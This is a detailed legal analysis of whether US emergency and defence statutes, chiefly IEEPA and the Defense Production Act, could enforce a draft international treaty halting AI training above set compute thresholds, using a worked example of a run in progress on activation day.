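# National emergency powers and contingent statutes for carrying out an international AI halt

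## What an international AI halt asks of national law

An international AI halt is an agreement between states to stop AI training above a set scale for a period. The scale is usually set by a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. The obligation to stop can apply from the day the agreement enters into force, or only once an agreed event, called the activation, occurs. The parties are governments, but the organisations that train the largest models are mostly companies, so each government also needs a power in its own law to make a company stop a training run.

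No states have agreed to a halt, but a complete draft treaty exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want a halt because they think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the text as a starting point and disclaims policy expertise. A negotiated treaty would surely differ, but the draft's numbers and deadlines make it possible to check whether a given statute could carry it out.

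### What the draft would prohibit

The draft defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, from initial training on a large dataset (pre-training) to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (post-training). It sets limits on chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
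|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, including all further training of models older than the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Holding a cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The training limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number above 10²⁵ at about 30 as of 2025, the first being GPT-4. A halt on these terms would forbid companies to train models as large as some they have already built, as well as larger ones, though people could keep using existing models. The drafters wanted a margin for better training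 methods, which keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A statute that copies the limits will therefore need a way to revise them.

Article V gives each state 120 days to find every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents and bring it into a facility that the state has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical secretariat. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years of continuous use to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is partly why the article leaves out smaller clusters. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but operators must accept continuous on-site monitoring and power off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot determine. Moving chips requires fourteen days' notice and the technical body's approval. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, so that new chips go straight into monitored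 facilities.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and into ways of spreading a training run over unmonitored sites. The technical body decides which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. These restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the hardest to enforce, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that any halt longer than a few months needs some version of them, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers reach dangerous capabilities under the threshold. States must also stop anyone from funding, hosting or teaching banned research. The drafters had in mind a company that evades a ban by hiring an employee in a second country to operate chips remotely in a third. Each of the three states would have to prohibit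 its own part of the arrangement.

### Why the treaty does not bind the company

Under Article IV, each state party agrees to ban training above the limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry it out. A government that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it. A company that kept training above the limits would put its government in breach of the treaty without necessarily breaking any law itself. Scher and colleagues expect governments to legislate, and Article IX obliges each state to create or empower a domestic agency and to enact or amend statutes so that people who do banned research face penalties. For training, Article IV requires only that states "ban and prohibit" it, and leaves the means to each state.

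American lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can apply it without a further act of the legislature. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexican nationals were entitled to a review of their convictions in US state courts because officials had not informed them of their rights under a treaty on consular relations. President George W. Bush then determined that state courts should give effect to the ruling. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum was law that Texas had to obey. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if its own terms convey that it is self-executing and the United States ratifies it on that basis. Under the United Nations Charter, each member state "undertakes to comply" with the international court's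 decisions, and the majority read those words as a commitment to future action by the political branches. MIRI's text has similar wording, "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit," so a US court would very probably treat it as non-self-executing.

### What a president can order alone

A president might still try to order the developer to stop. The framework for judging such an order comes from the Korean War, when, as the National Constitution Center recounts, President Truman took control of the country's steel mills by executive order so that a labour dispute would not interrupt production. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority. Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote a concurring opinion that sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress:

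1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not act on the subject.

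Jackson thought the grouping somewhat over-simplified, but the majority in *Medellin* adopted it as the accepted framework. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set out three procedures for such situations and Truman had used none of them.

An order to stop a training run falls into the first category if a statute covers it. Without a statute, government lawyers would want to argue for the second, on the ground that Congress has said nothing about halting AI training, but *Medellin* makes that harder. The majority reasoned that the United States ratifies a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it has no domestic effect of its own, and that this understanding implicitly forbids the president to give it domestic effect by himself. The president's memorandum in that case therefore fell into the third category. On that logic, a ratified halt treaty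 with no implementing statute could leave a president in a weaker position than no treaty at all. A judge might confine the reasoning to its facts, since the memorandum was a directive to state courts and not to a company. The Supreme Court also left presidents free to comply with a treaty by other constitutional means, which would include using any statute that already gives them power over companies.

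### Emergency powers, licences and laws passed in advance

An emergency power is a legal power that the executive may use only after declaring or finding an emergency. Such powers already exist, and one official can use them quickly, but legislators wrote them with other crises in mind, so the wording may not fit a training run. Emergency powers also have a bad history, which explains many of the limits on them. Jackson suspected that they "tend to kindle emergencies", and he contrasted Germany with France. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used that power more than 250 times in thirteen years. The French "state of siege" needed a grant from parliament, which could also end it. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

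A standing licence is a permit that a business needs in ordinary times and that a regulator can suspend or revoke without finding that an emergency exists. Permits often come with inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If large training runs needed a standing licence, regulators could carry out a halt by suspending a handful of permits. But the licensing system has to be running before activation, and it can't stop a developer who never needed a permit.

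The third basis is a contingent statute, a law already enacted whose operative rules take effect only when a stated condition is met. If the operative rule is a prohibition on AI training, the law is a dormant halt statute. Its trigger clause sets out what must happen, and who must find that it has happened, before the prohibition applies. The legislature thus decides the response beforehand, rather than leaving it to the executive as an emergency power does, and only the finding remains to be made. The drawbacks are that legislators must describe an event and a technology they have not yet seen, and that letting an international body make the finding raises constitutional objections.

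A government with none of these can pass a new law after activation. The United States has usually met comparable obligations this way, at least in the cases that Scher and colleagues cite. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 after the convention was ratified, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the Montreal Protocol was ratified. A new statute can fit the treaty exactly and puts the president in Jackson's first category, but a training run can finish before Congress passes it.

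### A training run on the day of activation

Suppose a US developer is six weeks into a training run when the US government receives notice of activation. Some of the developer's investors and staff are foreign. It leases chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s from a cloud company, which runs them in two data centres, one in the United States and one abroad.

At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of that size performs about 10²⁰ operations a second. The run would have crossed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours, and after six weeks it would have used about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 360 times the limit. The draft is unclear about how to treat a half-finished run. Its rule for older models covers any training on "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". If that includes a partly trained model, the developer may use another 10²³ FLOP, which would take about seventeen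 minutes. If it does not, the run is already over the limit. Restarting the count at zero on activation would allow less than three hours of further training. The run ends that day under any of these readings, but a national statute should choose one, because a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in the run will have lawyers looking for ambiguities.

### The five tests

To carry out the halt considered here, a legal power must apply to domestic AI training, take effect within days, bind the owners of chips and data centres, permit inspection, and be able to last for years.

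Domestic reach comes first because the developer is an American company working largely at home, and Article IV covers every entity in a state's jurisdiction. The example includes foreign investors, foreign staff and a data centre abroad because sanctions and export laws concern dealings with foreigners. Without these foreign links, the run would be just as dangerous, but the government may not have the legal power to stop it.

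Speed matters mainly for the stop order, because a finished model is hard to take back. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Training also saves intermediate copies, so the developer in the example has something to keep even if it stops at once. The chip inventory has 120 days, so a slower power could be enough for it.

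When a developer leases chips from a cloud company, an order addressed only to the developer would leave the cloud company free to lease them to another customer. If the developer ignored the order, the government would also have no power to make the cloud company shut the chips off. Most of the duties in Articles V and VII (registration, monitoring, notice of transfers) fall in practice on whoever operates the hardware. If the hardware is abroad, its operator is subject to a second government, which needs its own legal power over the building.

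Other states will want to verify for themselves that the training run has stopped. Under Article X of the treaty, a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, calling for a challenge inspection. In addition to forbidding training, national law must therefore let officials, including foreign ones, enter private premises. It must also let domestic investigators demand sales records and question technicians about undeclared clusters.

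Emergency powers look weakest on duration. MIRI's draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If a power needed frequent renewal, each renewal would expose the halt to a new political fight, and the other parties would know it. The draft also requires a state that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and spend that year helping to remove its large chip clusters or put them permanently out of use, so the state needs legal control over their owners for at least a year after it decides to leave.

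## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main US statute for economic sanctions. It was the sole or primary basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of what the US government could do about AI without new legislation. A president could sign an IEEPA order on the day of activation, but Congress wrote the act for dealings with foreigners, and a training run may involve very few of them.

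### From a declaration to an order

The president first declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets out a procedure but does not define an emergency. He publishes the declaration, sends it to Congress and names the statutory powers he means to use. To use IEEPA, he must also identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may use IEEPA's powers only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.

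The *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter of the U.S. Code lets the president investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit the acquisition, holding, use, transfer or export of property, and transactions involving it. He may also block property while an investigation is pending. These powers cover only property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest", and the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction.

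Some of the supporting provisions would be useful in a halt. The president can make anyone keep records of the transactions he regulates and report on them under oath. A company that obeys an order in good faith is not liable for doing so, so a developer could not successfully sue its cloud provider for cutting off access to chips. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the offending transaction, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, so owners would keep their chips, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

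### Could it stop a domestic training run?

A government lawyer would need to defend three premises:

1. AI training by rivals abroad is an unusual and extraordinary threat, and stopping the run at home helps to deal with it.
2. Foreign investors or customers have an interest in property involved in the run.
3. Training is a use of that property, or a transaction involving it.

The claim of a foreign threat is probably the easiest to defend. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-controlled technology companies, and a declaration about foreign AI laboratories would look similar. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020), judges generally defer heavily to broad executive readings of IEEPA, though not without limit.

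Activating a halt makes the claim harder to support, however. If the other parties have also stopped training, the foreign danger has shrunk, and the main concern is an American training run. The president would have to argue that foreign governments will let their own companies resume if the American run continues. That may well be true, but the government would then be restricting the developer to influence other governments, and the act allows the president to use its powers only to deal with the declared threat. States outside the agreement are a more straightforward foreign threat, but the government would need to explain how stopping an American run slows down theirs.

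The premise about foreign property is weaker. In the running example, some of the developer's investors are foreign, but under ordinary company law they own shares in the developer, not the model it is training or the chips it leases. A government lawyer would reply that "any interest" is about as broad as statutory language gets, and that IEEPA lets the president define its terms by regulation. That reply is convincing for a developer that a foreign company owns outright. It is not convincing for a small minority stake, because by the same reasoning a single foreign shareholder would expose almost any listed American company to emergency control of its whole business. Foreign customers provide an even weaker basis for using IEEPA, because someone who pays for access to a current model has a contract for a service and no obvious claim on the next model. A developer could also remove the basis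 for the government's power over it by buying out its foreign investors or closing its foreign accounts.

It is easier to show that training is a "use", a word in the statute, because a company that trains a model uses chips. Leasing the chips is a transaction. But the foreign interest has to be in the same property that the developer uses. If foreigners hold only shares, the president can restrict dealings in those shares but cannot stop the training run. To do that, he needs a foreign interest in the chips, the data centre or the model.

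A foreign interest is most likely to exist at the data centre abroad, because its landlord, its power supplier and some of its contractors are probably foreign. The president could forbid the American cloud company to take part in transactions with them. IEEPA therefore gives him a stronger claim to authority over the part of the training run abroad than over the part at home, where the developer could continue training with fewer chips.

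### The exception for information

IEEPA gives the president no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it added new media such as CD-ROMs to the statute's examples of informational materials and specified that the exception applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A separate exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

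The exceptions mattered little to technology companies until August 2020, when President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department then prohibited American companies from providing five kinds of service, from distributing the app to hosting its data. Government lawyers argued that these rules covered only dealings between businesses, not users. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument a few hours before the app stores would have had to remove TikTok. He found that the purpose and effect of the rules was to reduce the number of American users to zero, so the government was at least indirectly regulating what those users sent and received across borders.

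A month later, in *Marland v. Trump*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions at the request of three people who made TikTok videos. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports that she found the videos "expressive and informative". She considered the rules' effect on the exchange of information, and thought cutting off 100 million American users was "in no way tangential" to it.

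Nichols used a different test when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the remaining prohibitions in December. He asked what the government was trying to control, and looked for the answer in its own documents. This test came from *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld limits on travel to Cuba even though they kept a businessman from going there to import posters. The government was trying to deprive Cuba of hard currency, and the loss of the posters was incidental. In the TikTok documents, by contrast, officials had named Chinese propaganda and the export of users' data as the two dangers. Information was therefore a target of the ban, although the prohibitions fell on hosting companies and app stores.

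The government objected that Nichols had misread its purpose. It said the orders were about metadata, such as location and browsing histories, and that users could post the same videos elsewhere (Jeydel and Egan, 2021, *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, American Society of International Law).

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the order against the Chinese messaging app WeChat in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). She relied on the users' free-speech claim rather than IEEPA's exception.

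It is unclear whether the exception covers model weights. Weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and developers store and send them as ordinary files. The phrase "any information" easily covers such a file, and Congress named CD-ROMs, which often carried software. But most of the listed examples, such as films, photographs and artworks, are things that people read, watch or listen to. In discussing free speech, the Institute for Law & AI argues that weights tell a computer what to do and that no human can read them, but it treats their status under IEEPA as uncertain. The exception also does not protect exports that the government already controls for national-security reasons under certain export laws. Published weights that anyone can download probably have a better claim to protection than secret ones.

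Even if weights are informational materials, the exception protects only imports and exports, so it does not cover a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there. An order whose real object is to stop training should pass Nichols's test. But the government must also show a foreign threat, and some of the most natural ones to cite, that foreign spies will steal the weights or that hostile states will get American models, involve information crossing a border. If officials cite these threats in the supporting memorandum, the developer can argue, as TikTok did, that the order's true target is the flow of information. Officials would do better to cite what foreign laboratories are training.

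In the running example, if the data centres at home and abroad are working on one model, they may send each other partly trained weights throughout the run, and the developer could call this an export of information. The government might answer that an unfinished model isn't protected, since a Treasury regulation excludes materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Nichols thought the regulation went too far, because it allowed every restriction on such materials, whatever its purpose.

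### The tariff ruling of 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court most recently interpreted the verbs that a halt order would use in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and had used IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decided the case. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

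Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word that covers much of what a government does. But it does not usually include taxing, and the government could not find another statute in which it did. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so if "regulate" included taxing, as the government argued, part of the act would be unconstitutional. No president had read IEEPA as allowing tariffs during its first half century.

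None of this prevents a president from using IEEPA to forbid something. The government had argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them. Roberts replied that a tariff is different in kind because it raises revenue. That objection does not apply to a halt, which raises no revenue, and IEEPA's text includes the word "prohibit".

Another passage is less helpful to the government. Roberts described each of the verbs as a way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A company with American owners and customers is not a foreign actor, and it is not engaged in foreign commerce when it trains a model in an American data centre. The decision did not depend on this description, and the majority declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends. Still, a developer's lawyers would quote the description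 prominently in their brief.

The justices split over the major questions doctrine, and there was no majority for using it to narrow IEEPA. The doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to tariffs, because tariffs are connected with foreign affairs.

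The nine justices' votes on a halt are hard to predict. In rejecting the dissenters' argument, Roberts stressed that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs. An order that carries out an agreement with other states is easier to defend as foreign policy than a tariff is. But an IEEPA order to stop an American company's research at home would be at least as novel as the tariffs were, and Roberts gave heavy weight to their lack of precedent. I expect a court would uphold an order against a foreign-owned developer and strike down one based only on a developer having a few foreign shareholders.

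The timing of a court's decision could matter as much as the result. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided. The TikTok prohibitions, by contrast, never took effect. A one-week injunction would allow the cluster in the running example to do another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 60 times the draft treaty's limit.

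### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI ranked IEEPA among the more promising existing powers, but concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would need new legislation. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, already used IEEPA for a narrower purpose, relying on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dated from 2015. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that might let one of them train a model useful for such attacks. The Institute thought a president could go further and require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling access to their models abroad.

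President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the legal case for measures like these looks much the same after *Learning Resources*, because each involves a foreign customer. The ruling weakens the case more for applying IEEPA to training done entirely within the United States, which the Institute's examples did not cover. The Institute's question about model weights remains open because the tariff case did not involve IEEPA's exception for information.

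### The five tests

| Test | Developer owned by a foreign company | Developer in the running example | Developer with only American owners, staff and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to domestic training | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Takes effect within days | Yes, unless a court blocks it | Yes, but with a high risk of an injunction | No power to use |
| Binds owners of chips and data centres | Probably | Probably abroad, doubtful at home | No |
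| Permits inspection | Records and sworn reports | The same, for transactions with a foreign interest | No |
| Can last for years | Yes | Only while the foreign interest remains | No power to use |

A foreign parent company has an interest in its subsidiary's whole business, so the government would not have to trace a foreign claim to particular chips. It could order the developer to stop and forbid the cloud company to serve the developer. The TikTok ban was first due to take effect 52 days after the president's order, because he gave the Commerce Department 45 days to list the transactions it would cover. A president who had the text ready could make an order effective immediately.

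IEEPA's inspection powers are weak even over foreign-owned developers. Officials can investigate, demand documents and require sworn reports, but the act does not mention entering a building or giving foreign inspectors access within 24 hours, which the draft treaty requires.

One advantage of IEEPA is that a president can use it for longer than most emergency powers. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which was declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end one against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. But a later president can end one at any time, which would worry the other parties to a halt.

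The president could still use IEEPA at the border against a developer with no foreign owners, staff or customers. Most advanced AI chips come from factories abroad, and he could block new shipments as property in which a foreign seller has an interest. That would limit the developer's later training runs but would not stop a run on chips already installed.

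## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It requires neither a foreign threat nor a foreign interest in property, so, unlike IEEPA, it could apply to a developer with only American owners, staff and customers. The president doesn't have to declare a national emergency either. But Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War to increase production for the armed forces, and it is doubtful whether a president can use it to make a company do less.

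### Orders, information and legal protection

Title I of the Act contains the power to compel. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates this power into two functions. The first is the priority order, which requires a supplier to perform the government's contract before any other. Defence officials use these orders routinely, including for software. The second, broader function lets the president make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

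Wilfully disobeying the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that has put hundreds of millions of dollars into a training run, so the government would rely on the threat of prison and on court injunctions.

Three sections of Title VII would support a halt. Section 705 lets officials demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when they need the information to administer or enforce the Act. Section 707 protects anyone from liability for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that cut off a developer to comply with an order would have a defence if the developer sued. Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims.

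### Could an allocation order forbid training?

Allocating something to one user can mean denying it to another. When the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, it refused the metal to some manufacturers. The Act's power to allocate materials, services and facilities seems to cover AI computing, since a data centre is a facility and leasing chips is a service. On this reading, the president could let a cloud company keep leasing its chips on condition that no customer uses them for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commerce Department's regulations also support this reading, because they provide for allocation directives that require a company to stop producing an item or that prohibit the use of particular materials, services or facilities.

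The Act's "national defense" requirement would probably not be much of an obstacle. Its definition includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, and presidents have read it generously. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition to subsidise industries they favour. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million of DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). It had already set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. If a gas pipeline counts as national defence, preventing a dangerous AI system should count as well.

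The stronger objection is that all these uses of the Act increase the supply of something. The rationed metals went into weapons, two administrations redirected medical supplies to American patients during the coronavirus pandemic, and the energy money pays for new capacity. The government did close gold mines in 1942, under earlier wartime powers, but it did so to free miners and machinery for metals the war effort needed. A halt would forbid the most valuable use of the chips without sending them anywhere else.

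Other parts of the Act and its regulations fit this narrower view. The Commerce Department's stated policy is to allocate only when priority orders can't secure enough supply or would disrupt the civilian economy too badly. Title I also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious dislocation. He would struggle to make that finding about chips he wants to keep away from training. An order to two data centres might not count as controlling general distribution, but a rule for every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents probably would.

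A developer could also argue that a president can't use the word "allocate" to recover a lapsed power to take over property. The original Act had a separate title on requisitioning property. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government would reply that owners keep their chips under a halt and lose only one use of them.

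Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker describes its language as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein expects the major questions doctrine to count against orders that go far beyond priority access to existing products, although only three justices relied on that doctrine in the tariff case. But Congress plainly meant the Act to authorise some economic compulsion. An allocation order against a wholly American developer therefore has a better chance of surviving in court than an IEEPA order would, but a judge who considers purpose and practice as well as wording would probably strike it down.

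A priority order might be safer. The government could order computing time equal to 100,000 H100s from the cloud company in the running example, and use it to run existing models for cyber defence or to test them for dangerous capabilities. The cloud company would have to fill that order before honouring the developer's lease. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for "a service not performed", but a cloud company sells computing time to anyone who pays. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the government would pay $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. A judge might still call the order a pretext if the government had no real use for so much capacity. The method also would not work well against a developer that owns its data centres and sells only access to finished models. A priority order could give the government some extra weeks while Congress legislates.

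### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 used Title VII's information power as well as IEEPA. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

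The run in the example would have passed the order's training threshold after about twelve days. But the cluster rule might not have covered its hardware, because the order counted only machines in a single data centre and the example splits its chips between two. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of clusters about 6,000 times smaller than the order's threshold. A president who revived the rule to carry out the treaty's 120-day inventory would have to lower the threshold and count all chips under common control together.

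Revoking the order left the statutory power in place. Republicans had called the reporting rule "overreach", even though it only required companies to provide information. As a precedent, the rule helps the government argue that the Act applies to AI companies, but it gives little support to an order to stop training.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", and Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed by that Friday. Rozenshtein wrote his analysis the day after the meeting, before any formal order, and assumed that Hegseth meant Title I. He argued that what the Act could compel depended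 on what the Pentagon demanded.

A demand for priority access to Claude on Anthropic's usual terms would have been lawful and uncontroversial. The legality of demanding the same model without the contractual restrictions was harder to judge. The government could argue that the product was unchanged and that the allocation power covers the conditions of supply. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government, but he agreed with Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the DPA applies to AI, that neither side was certain to win.

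Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been the hardest demand to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things the companies don't ordinarily produce, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly in the Act. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

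An order to stop training avoids Baker's objection, because the developer would not have to make anything, but it would still depend on the same broad reading of "conditions". If a court let the Pentagon rewrite the terms on which Anthropic supplies Claude, government lawyers could cite the ruling to support limits on how a cloud company's customers use its chips. The argument about "services" could also help, because under it the president could allocate training itself.

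Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order. A court can sometimes grant one within days. If a company responded to a halt order in the same way, the training run would at least stop before the first hearing, though a judge could let it resume soon afterwards.

### How rival laboratories could pause together

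A company might prefer to stop voluntarily if its rivals stopped too. But an agreement between competitors to limit output is the clearest kind of antitrust violation. It can be a crime, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. AI laboratories that privately agreed to stop training for a year would risk prosecution and lawsuits even if their only motive was safety.

Section 708 offers a defence if the government initiates the agreement and follows a set procedure:

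1. The president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or the programmes that prepare for it. President Trump made this finding about munitions on 11 June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Trump Invokes Cold War-Era Law to Boost Munitions Production* reports.
2. He consults the companies or delegates the task to a Senate-confirmed official, who needs the attorney general's approval to begin. For munitions he chose Hegseth.
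3. The official issues rules for developing agreements. Officials chair the meetings and keep a transcript, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can monitor them.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement can then run for up to five years. Renewal requires a new certification and a new finding.

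To use the defence, a participant sued under federal or state antitrust law must prove that it followed the procedure and stayed within the agreement. A participant whose executives settled the real terms privately would lose the defence.

For an AI pause, the agreement should cover cloud companies as well as developers, set a compute threshold, and specify what happens to unfinished training runs. It should not cover prices, customers or hiring, because the antitrust defence protects only conduct within the agreement's terms. The companies could also consent to visits by foreign inspectors.

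The munitions firms want to cooperate to make more weapons, so a pause would be a new use of section 708. But its wording suits a halt better than Title I's does. An agreement must "help provide for the national defense" but need not increase production, and the president need only find that conditions "may" pose a threat. The participants would have little reason to sue over an agreement they had chosen to join. A smaller rival might sue if it thought the market leaders were protecting their position, and the attorney general's written finding would then be valuable evidence for the defendants.

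Speed is a problem unless the government starts early. The munitions effort took nine months to reach the president's announcement, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. In CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, described the purpose as bringing companies into talks about supply problems. Much of the negotiating therefore still lay ahead. For an AI halt, officials would need to complete the whole procedure in advance and have the companies sign an agreement to stop when it is activated.

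Even then, a laboratory could refuse to sign the agreement or later withdraw. One holdout might be enough to make the others reconsider, and a government that relied on consent alone would not meet its treaty duty to prohibit training. Officials could hint at a Title I order to keep companies participating. Baker thinks the possibility of using the Act sometimes gets results through consultation, but companies have less reason to fear an allocation order if the legal case for it is weak. The antitrust defence also doesn't protect companies from foreign competition authorities, which might object if American companies coordinated a pause that affected their markets.

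### The Act's expiry date

Congress has always given the DPA a sunset clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950. It let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended them to 30 January and then to 30 September 2026.

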